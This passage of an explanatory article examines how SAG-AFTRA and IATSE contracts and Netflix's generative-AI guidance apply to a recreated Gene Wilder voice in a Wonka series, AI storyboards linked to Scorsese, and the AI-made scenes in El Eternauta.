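The cast is the best evidence that there was a contract. SAG-AFTRA forbids its members to work for producers who haven't signed with it, and Howie Mandel, Nick Cannon and Wayne Brady, who host games in the series as holograms, are almost certainly members. A SAG-AFTRA agreement probably covered their work, and it may or may not have covered the narrator.

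SAG-AFTRA could settle the question, but it doesn't seem to have commented publicly on the Wilder voice.

### What the Code requires for a dead performer

Under SAG-AFTRA's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2024), Wilder's voice would probably count as an "independently created digital replica". The term covers something made with digital technology that meets these conditions:

- It gives a clear impression of a human performer whose voice or likeness people can recognise.
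- It performs a role.
- The producer has not employed the real performer to play that role in the programme.

Netflix could argue that its on-screen notice prevents the first of these, since viewers know they aren't hearing a recording of Wilder. This argument seems weak, because any producer could then avoid the rules by adding a caption.

Before using the replica, a producer must get written consent that includes a "reasonably specific description of the intended use". Permission to use Wilder's voice "in new productions" would probably be too vague, while permission to narrate a nine-part competition as Wonka should be specific enough. A second series might need new consent, unless the original consent covered it.

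If the performer died without consenting, the producer needs consent from whoever represents the performer's rights under the applicable law, so the contract doesn't remove the uncertainty about Connecticut law. The union can consent instead if the producer can't identify or find the representative, but Karen Wilder was easy to find.

These terms don't require the producer to tell viewers about the replica, so Netflix's notice went further than the Code requires. They also don't require the producer to tell the union about each replica, but SAG-AFTRA can ask each company for a meeting at least twice a year to discuss its use of generative AI, including any system for tracking replicas.

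The 2024 terms set no minimum fee, so the producer and the estate negotiate the amount. The producer must also pay contributions on that fee to the union's health and retirement plans. In Wilder's case the fee would presumably go to his estate, while the contributions would help fund benefits for other performers.

If the production used speech-to-speech conversion, it may also have needed consent from the narrator who recorded Wonka's lines. A narrator working under the Code would be a performer too, and a producer generally needs a performer's permission to alter a recording digitally. The Code makes an exception for changes of "pitch or tone", but turning one person's voice into another's goes well beyond ordinary sound editing.

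An arbitrator, not a court, would hear a claim that a producer had broken these rules. The arbitrator could award only money, so even a clear breach would not have led to an order that Netflix remove Wilder's voice from the series.

### What changed in July 2026

Netflix announced the recreated voice on 30 June 2026, the last day of SAG-AFTRA's 2023 film and television agreement. The next agreement began the following day and runs until 30 June 2030. Members approved it with more than 91% of the vote, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*.

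The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) sets out the main changes on AI. The residuals in the table are payments performers receive when a programme is shown again or in a new market.

| | 2023 agreement | 2026 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Fee for an independently created replica | Freely negotiated | At least the daily rate for an actor |
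| Residuals for that replica | Left to negotiation | Due whenever a human performer would earn them |
| Using a replica to dub an actor into another language | No consent needed | Consent needed if filming starts on or after 1 July 2027 |
| Using a replica during a strike | No specific ban | Banned if the use needs consent and the performer could refuse to work |
| Replica made from ordinary footage, without a scan | Status unclear | Has the same protection as one made from a scan |
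| Selling a replica to another company | No specific rule | The producer stays responsible unless the union approves the buyer, who must accept the same duties |

The new minimum fee matters more to little-known performers than to Wilder's estate. The daily rate was $1,246 in the final year of the old agreement, and a 3% rise in July took it to about $1,283. If Wonka's lines had counted as one day's work for each of the nine episodes, the minimum for the series would have been about $11,547. Wilder's estate can probably ask for far more because his voice is famous.

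Residuals could be worth more to an estate in the long run, because under the old terms it had to negotiate for any share of later showings. They would also give a less famous actor's family continuing income from a clone, which a single fee does not.

The film and television agreement doesn't cover game shows, but the 2025 version of the Code includes a promise to adopt the AI terms that SAG-AFTRA won in the 2026 talks. Those terms should therefore apply to shows like *Wonka*, but they probably came too late for *Wonka* itself, which Eureka filmed in late 2025.

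### Replicas and invented performers

The most contested part of the 2026 talks concerned "synthetics", AI-made performers who don't resemble any identifiable person. The best-known is Tilly Norwood, a computer-generated actress. People expected SAG-AFTRA to demand a "Tilly tax", which would require producers who used a synthetic to pay a union fund what they would have paid an actor. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* reports that the studios refused to consider it.

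The producers agreed instead that they don't intend to use a synthetic in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the production. A producer who wants to use one must notify the union and bargain over it. If the talks fail, the union can take the case to an arbitrator, who may award more than an actor would have earned. The contract doesn't define "significant additional value", but the producer must show that the synthetic offers more than either a live performer or a digital replica of one would.

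Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, told TheWrap that replicas and synthetics can do much the same things. The main difference, in his view, is that a replica is based on a union performer who has to consent and be paid. He also thinks that uncertainty about how an arbitrator would rule will deter studios.

His argument for preferring replicas is convincing for living performers, who can refuse the work or earn money from it, but much less so for dead ones. The fee for Wilder's voice would go to his estate, and living narrators would be no better off than if Netflix had used an invented voice. Yet under the Code, Netflix would have had to notify the union and offer to bargain before giving an invented voice a human part. To use Wilder's voice, it only had to get his estate's consent and pay a fee. The rules therefore make it simpler to bring back a famous dead actor than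 to invent a new voice, although either choice could take the part from a living actor.

### What the crew contract says about AI

Art Directors Guild members work under the Basic Agreement between the studios and IATSE, the guild's parent union. That agreement runs from 1 August 2024 to 31 July 2027. The guild also has its own agreements, which set pay and job categories for its crafts. The illustrators' agreement covers storyboard artists.

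The 2024 Basic Agreement was IATSE's first with detailed terms on AI. Work that members do with an AI tool remains union work, so a studio can't avoid paying an illustrator the union rate by asking for prompts instead of drawings. Employers can require members to use AI, but can't make them write prompts in a way that causes another covered employee to lose work. The agreement also provides for training and for talks with the studios about the technology, which give IATSE some influence but no veto.

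The limit on prompts would be hard to enforce for storyboards. If a production tells its only illustrator to use FLUX and shortens the job, no other employee has lost work. If the production would once have hired a second illustrator, the union would have to show that this person was displaced rather than simply never hired.

An older section of the contract, on technological change, generally lets producers introduce new equipment, but people who permanently lose their jobs as a result may be entitled to retraining or severance pay. This helps someone with a steady studio job more than a storyboard artist who moves from film to film, because a producer can stop hiring the artist without dismissing them.

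### Is storyboarding the guild's work?

The guild is right that storyboarding is one of its crafts, but its members don't have an exclusive right to draw storyboards. Its contracts set the terms for people studios hire to do the work. They don't require every film to have a storyboard artist, and directors have drawn their own boards for decades.

Scorsese's use of FLUX is harder to classify because the promotional video shows other people typing the prompts. The strength of the guild's claim depends on who made the pictures, who they were made for, and what happened to them afterwards.

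| Who makes the storyboard | Strength of the guild's claim |
|---|---|
| Scorsese draws it by hand | Very weak, because this is an old and accepted practice |
| Scorsese writes the prompts and shows the pictures to his team | Weak, if the pictures only explain his ideas |
| A software company's staff write the prompts for an advertisement | Weak, because the company isn't a film studio bound by the contract |
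| A film's production company pays someone outside the union to make storyboards or concept art with AI | Strong, if the contract covers the production |

The last case should worry the guild most, because a studio could call an AI operator the director's assistant even if that person does an illustrator's job. The guild would have a good argument that the work matters more than the job title or the software.

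Location is also a problem for Local 800, whose work is centred in Los Angeles. Scorsese is based in New York, where Black Forest Labs filmed the video, and art directors and scenic artists there generally belong to another IATSE branch, United Scenic Artists Local 829. TheWrap reports that Apple and Studiocanal are co-producing Scorsese's next film, *What Happens at Night*. Even if that production used FLUX in place of an illustrator, a different branch might have to bring the complaint, or the contract might not apply to work done in Europe.

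The guild therefore has a stronger case for seeking new contract terms than for accusing Scorsese of breaking the existing ones. IATSE has to negotiate a new Basic Agreement before the current one expires on 31 July 2027. It could ask for notice whenever a production uses AI images for storyboards or concept art, a minimum number of weeks of work for an illustrator on films that use them, or a rule that only guild members may prepare such images for the art department. It could cite Scorsese's announcement as a well-known example.

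### Netflix's rules for its producers

In August 2025, Netflix published guidance on generative AI for the companies that make its programmes. TVBEurope's *Netflix publishes GenAI guidance for creators* lists five principles. A producer who can't confirm that a planned use meets all of them has to ask Netflix before going ahead.

The table shows how these rules apply to the recreated voice and to a hypothetical case in which a Netflix film uses FLUX for storyboards. Scorsese's new film isn't a Netflix production, so Netflix's guidance doesn't apply to it.

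| Principle | Wonka's voice | AI storyboards on a Netflix film |
|---|---|---|
| The result doesn't copy identifiable features of material the producer doesn't own | It copies Wilder's voice on purpose, with the estate's consent | Depends on the picture |
| The tool doesn't store, reuse or train on production data | Doubtful, if ElevenLabs trained a model on recordings from the production | Depends on the terms of the service |
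| The tool runs in a secure company system where possible | Not disclosed | Depends on the terms of the service |
| The material is temporary and won't be in the finished programme | No | Yes |
| AI doesn't replace or generate performances or union work without consent | The estate consented | Unclear, if a guild artist would have done the work |

The recreated voice clearly fails the fourth principle, because viewers hear it throughout the series. The producers could still use it, but they needed to consult Netflix. According to ETCentric's *Netflix Publishes Partner Guidelines for GenAI Production Use*, using AI-generated material in a finished programme requires written approval in advance. Netflix presumably gave that approval, since it announced the voice itself.

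Broadcast reports that producers also need "explicit and documented" consent to create a digital voice or likeness of a real performer, and that they should avoid prompts or other inputs that refer to dead people without the appropriate permission. Netflix says it had the estate's consent, which would satisfy both rules if it was in writing. The guidance doesn't require producers to consider whether the dead person would have liked the result.

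Storyboards get much less scrutiny. Creative Bloq's *Netflix's new AI rules are a bit hypocritical* reports that Netflix generally accepts AI for research, storyboards and other material that won't appear on screen, if the use meets its other principles. Cartoon Brew lists concept sketches and mood boards among the low-risk uses.

Netflix judges whether a use is low risk mostly by what could go wrong for the production, such as a copyright claim or an angry actor. For the guild, storyboards are one of the riskiest uses, because its members make their living from them. The fifth principle partly addresses this, since it covers union work as well as performances, but it doesn't make clear whose consent a producer would need. An illustrator who agrees to use FLUX can't consent on behalf of a colleague who loses a job. Cineuropa describes the rule as a ban on replacing union-covered roles "without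 agreements in place", which suggests that the producer should deal with the union.

These are company rules, so the guild and Wilder's estate probably can't enforce them unless a contract incorporates them. Netflix decides whether its programmes comply. The principles were the same when the software developer Simon Willison quoted them on his blog in November 2025 (Willison (2025)), and Netflix does not seem to have announced a major revision since.

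### El Eternauta

Netflix published the guidance a few weeks after its co-chief executive Ted Sarandos praised the use of generative AI in *El Eternauta* (2025), an Argentine science-fiction series. The team had used it to show a building collapsing in Buenos Aires. Sarandos said they finished the sequence ten times faster than they could have with ordinary visual effects, and that it would otherwise have been too expensive for the series.

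He also called it the first AI-generated footage in a finished Netflix original. Cartoon Brew points out that Netflix Japan had already used AI for the backgrounds of the animated short *Dog and Boy* in January 2023. Netflix said then that the Japanese animation industry was short of workers, which annoyed many animators.

Under the guidance, the collapsing building would need approval because, like Wonka's voice, it appears in the finished programme. Unlike the voice, it doesn't recreate a real person, so there was no estate to consult and no need to consider what a dead actor would have wanted. It mainly raises the guild's question about storyboards, which is whether AI took work from artists or made possible a scene that the production would otherwise have dropped. If Sarandos is right about the budget, much of the work on that sequence would not have existed without AI. The effects company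 Control still delivered about 200 shots for the series, according to Creative Bloq.

*El Eternauta* and *Wonka* were also made outside the United States. StreamTV Insider's *Netflix publishes partner guidelines for GenAI use in content production* notes that Netflix operates in 190 countries, many of them not covered by Hollywood's union contracts. Local unions and laws may protect workers there. Where they don't, an artist who loses work to AI on a Netflix series may have to rely on the company to apply its own guidance.
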